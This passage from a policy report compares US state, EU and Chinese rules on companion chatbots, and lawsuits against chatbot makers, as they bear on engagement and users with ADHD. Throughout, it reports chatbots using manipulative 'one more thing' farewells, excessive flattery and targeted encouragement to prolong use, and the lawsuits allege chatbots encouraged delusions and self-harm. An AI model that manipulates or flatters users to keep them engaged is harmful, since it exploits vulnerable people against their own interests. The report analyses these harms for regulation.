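| Arousing curiosity to delay a goodbye | Not listed | Not listed |

Oregon's law covers rewards or affirmations delivered "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", if their purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a user spends. It therefore applies to both unpredictable and regular rewards, although *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) summarises it as a rule on variable rewards. The broader wording suits chatbots better, since a good chatbot rewards almost every message.

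The weak point is the word "purpose". Suppose a company tests five versions of a companion and releases the one teenagers return to most, which happens to be the most flattering. The company could say that nobody designed the flattery to hold anyone's attention. A teenager's lawyer could answer that choosing a version because teenagers return to it counts as a purpose. The text does not settle which is right.

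Neither Oregon's list nor Washington's includes the "one more thing" farewell, the tactic that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. Oregon bars farewells that play on distress, guilt or sympathy, but not those that play on curiosity. In Washington, a lawyer could argue that such a farewell discourages a break. But Washington's rule covers techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship, so it probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that stretches out a conversation about Roman history.

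Legislators in both states also softened their first drafts. An early version of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546* said an operator "may not cause" a companion to do these things, but the final law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent them. Washington's original bill likewise required operators to prohibit manipulative techniques, while the final version requires them to take reasonable measures to do so.

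Washington's law covers a wider range of chatbots than Oregon's. Oregon's law applies to a chatbot only if its design simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a personal dialogue. It probably wouldn't cover an assistant used to plan essays. Washington's law applies to any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for purely practical tools.

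Washington's and Oregon's laws also differ in when an operator must treat someone as a minor. Washington's rule applies if the operator knows the user's age or directs the chatbot at minors. Oregon's applies if the operator knows or "has reason to believe" that the user is a minor, which Gluck thinks will oblige companies to act on hints in what users write.

Washington protects adults slightly more than the other two states do. Operators there must tell every user that the chatbot is not human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterward. The student who planned her report from ten until one would get her second notice as she went to bed, and she would learn nothing new from it.

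### California's bills of 2026

Padilla introduced two more bills after SB 243. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) describes one that would have tightened the rules on sexually explicit material for minors. That bill contained nothing about engagement, so its outcome does not affect overuse.

SB 1119 went much further. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), and OpenAI supported it. The act is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It limits how long minors can chat and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

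The framework became law through SB 1119. A parallel bill, AB 2023, proposed the same framework, and its authors, Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, joined Senator Steve Padilla in authoring SB 1119, according to his office's *A Victory for Children*.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 version of SB 1119 would by default end each conversation with a child after an hour and limit total use to two hours a day. Only a parent could change these settings. Chatbots would send children no notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. or during school hours. They would also keep no memory of earlier conversations unless a parent agreed, which would remove one way for a model to learn a child's weaknesses.

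That version banned only "excessively" sycophantic responses, meaning those likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. A chatbot that flattered children to keep them chatting would therefore comply unless its flattery was likely to do that. The bill also required operators to assess the "known vulnerabilities of children", which could reasonably include ADHD.

Legislators did not restore the bill's provision on unpredictable rewards in June. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supported the bill and asked them to add a ban on such rewards for children. Another group, Oakland Privacy, asked them to extend the bill to all users. A rule covering everyone would have protected adults with ADHD without the need to identify them.

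Some adults may get the protections by accident. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. If an operator chose the second option, its adult users would get time limits whether they wanted them or not. That will probably be rare, because from 2027 another California law will let parents set up a child's device to tell apps the user's age bracket, and companies will have good commercial reasons to sort users by age.

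### Why an age limit fits this trait badly

Legislators have reasons to protect children first: children have less experience, parents expect help, and courts allow more regulation of what companies offer children. But adults with ADHD also discount delayed rewards more steeply than other adults, and in Jackson and MacKillop's meta-analysis this gap was about as large as the one among minors.

When a student with ADHD turns 18 in her last year of school, she loses the protection of the default time limit and the rules against manipulative farewells. She still has ADHD, and she may soon leave home and have nobody to tell her to go to bed. Adults can set limits for themselves, but no rule in these three states requires companies to offer them a limit that is hard to override.

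### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of AI practices outright, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. Point 1(b) of the article concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people, including adults. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To find a breach, a regulator would have to establish four things:

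1. An AI system exploits a vulnerability of a person or group.
2. The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of that person or a member of that group.
4. The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The act takes its definition of disability from an EU accessibility directive, which covers people with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with barriers in society, may hinder them from taking part on equal terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, use the same definition. ADHD is persistent and by definition interferes with daily life, so many adults with the diagnosis should qualify,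 though those whose symptoms barely limit them might not.

Steep discounting alone almost certainly does not qualify. Everyone has some discount rate, and a high one is not in itself an impairment. It is also not a social or economic situation, by which the Commission means circumstances such as extreme poverty. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it, and the same reasoning would exclude impatience. The ban would therefore protect steep discounters without ADHD, who are the great majority, only if they had another qualifying condition or were in a qualifying situation.

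Even for a user with ADHD, exploitation may be hard to show. If an assistant ends every answer to every user with an offer, the company can say that it is not exploiting anyone's disability. A regulator might reply that the act covers effects as well as objectives. But the act uses the word "effect" for the distortion of behaviour, and exploitation is a separate requirement. The regulator's case would be stronger if the company had kept the offers after its own tests showed that users with ADHD stayed up much longer than others because of them. It would be stronger still if a model had learned to encourage only the users who found it hard to stop.

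Proving distortion requires comparing what people do with what they would have done otherwise. The best evidence would be a randomised comparison of models tuned for engagement and models that are not, but nobody has published one for users with ADHD. A regulator would have to either order the company to hand over its results or commission a study.

Harm must be significant, and the act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time. One late night would not count, but a year of late nights that ended in a lost job might, if the regulator could separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that makes it harder for someone with ADHD to keep a job.

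| | Adult with ADHD | Steep discounter with no other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying vulnerability | Often | Almost certainly not |
| Exploitation by the same offer to everyone | Doubtful | Not reached |
| Exploitation by targeting | Plausible | Not reached |
| Distortion and significant harm | Possible, but no study shows it | Not reached |

The Commission's guidelines include a similar example, a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively. The vulnerability in that case is age. Point 1(a) of the same article is the better route for other people who steeply discount future rewards. It protects everyone, and it bans subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that lead people into significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. Such techniques are hard to prove when the chatbot's behaviour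 emerged from training.

### The Digital Fairness Act and China's rules

EU consumer law already recognises vulnerable adults to some extent. Regulators normally judge a commercial practice by its effect on an average consumer. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, they can instead judge it by its effect on an average member of a group that is especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could have foreseen that effect. This wording may cover ADHD, but it does not cover impatience.

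The planned Digital Fairness Act could close part of that gap. The European Commission consulted the public on it from July to October 2025, asking about dark patterns, addictive design and personalised selling that takes advantage of people's weaknesses. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year, so the act does not yet bind any company. A rule against addictive features would help steep discounters more than another list of vulnerable groups, because nobody would have to prove that they belonged to a listed group.

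In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China took a more direct approach, publishing draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would bar providers from making dependence a design goal. Providers would have to assess how dependent users were and intervene if users showed signs of addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would remind the user to take a break, and providers could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave. The final rules may word these duties differently.

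Unlike the American rules on engagement, these duties covered adults. The rule on leaving would have applied to every manipulative farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including the one that arouses curiosity. The reminder is weaker, because a person whose preferences reverse late at night can dismiss it. Assessing dependence requires companies to monitor users' emotions and habits, and a company could use the same information to keep them chatting. Because the draft concerned emotional interaction, it might not have covered a plain assistant that kept improving someone's timetable.

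### Lawsuits over chatbot design

American consumer-protection and product-liability law has no general age limit, so adults can bring claims. The early cases concern deaths and severe harm. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide, sued Character.AI over the design of its companion chatbot. In May 2025 the judge rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage and let the case proceed on a product-liability theory. The parties have since settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

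After Adam Raine died, his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging among other things that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In November 2025, more families filed suits alleging that ChatGPT was emotionally manipulative. One of these suits concerns a 23-year-old man in Texas.

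*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. On this account, the lawsuits mainly concern safety claims and dangerous answers rather than harms such as lost sleep.

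An earlier letter dealt more directly with engagement. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chai. They called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns" and objected to chatbots that urge impulsive action. They asked companies to separate revenue decisions from model safety decisions, and to judge executives on safety outcomes as well as growth. These changes would benefit users of any age, but the letter does not legally require companies to make them.

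An adult with ADHD who lost sleep and missed deadlines would have a harder case to win than these families. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An injury can count as substantial if it does a small amount of harm to many people. Many state laws use similar tests. The company would argue that the user could have avoided the injury by closing the app. The user could best answer that ADHD makes stopping difficult and that the company knew its offers worked on people who were trying to stop.

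A product-liability claim would raise similar problems. The user would have to show that the design caused the harm, which would be difficult because people with ADHD also miss deadlines without using chatbots. In many states, the user could support the claim by pointing to a safer design that the company could have used, and a chatbot that simply says goodbye is easy and inexpensive to build. Courts also generally hold a wrongdoer responsible for the full injury even if an average person would have suffered less, so a company that had sold a defective design could not pay less because the user's ADHD made the harm worse. Even so, few lawyers would sue OpenAI over one person's missed deadlines, because the damages would be too small to justify the expense.

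### Free speech, vagueness and cost

Companies argue that rules on what a chatbot writes restrict speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The California committee's staff disagreed, relying partly on the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that an AI system has no speech rights of its own, though restricting it can violate people's rights. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 social media case that protection may weaken when software makes the choices instead of people.

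The question is far from settled, since the Florida ruling came from a trial court and the case never reached an appeal on the merits. Users also have a right to receive information, and that right is stronger for adults than for children. Rules on praise or affirmation are the most open to legal challenge, because an official must read what the chatbot wrote to decide whether it complied. A rule that a session must end when an adult has asked it to would be safer, because it applies regardless of topic and carries out the user's own wish.

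The complaint about vagueness applies more to some rules than others. TechNet asked whether a mock job interview meets a user's "social needs" under SB 243's definition. The committee replied that the phrase refers to belonging, as in friendship or family. That answers TechNet's example but leaves it unclear whether the definition covers a chatty study partner. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's definition of sycophancy subjective and asked for a list of specific prohibited conduct instead. Washington's law has such a list. Lists are easier to follow, but companies can work around them, and Washington's omits farewells that play on a user's curiosity.

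A legal test based on effects can be precise if it specifies what to measure. A regulator could ask for a company's A/B test results, reported separately for users who often say goodnight and then keep writing. It would still be hard to decide how large an effect is too large, and none of these state laws sets a numerical limit.

Trade groups' main cost objection is to annual risk assessments and outside audits, which the American Innovators Network says burden start-ups disproportionately. Differences between state rules add to the work. Gluck notes that Washington requires notices to minors every hour, while California and Oregon require them every three hours, and that some companies may send everyone the hourly notice. Lawsuits also cost the public money, about $1,000 per hour of courtroom time according to the Legislature's analysis of SB 243. These costs come mostly from proving compliance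 and checking ages. A company would spend little to remove a manipulative farewell, though it would lose the extra use the farewell brought in.

Such rules can also burden users. TechNet objected that SB 1119's time limits would apply to general assistants because the bill used SB 243's broad definition. A 17-year-old with ADHD who relies on an assistant to break an essay into steps could reach the two-hour limit halfway through writing it, and would then need a parent to change the setting.
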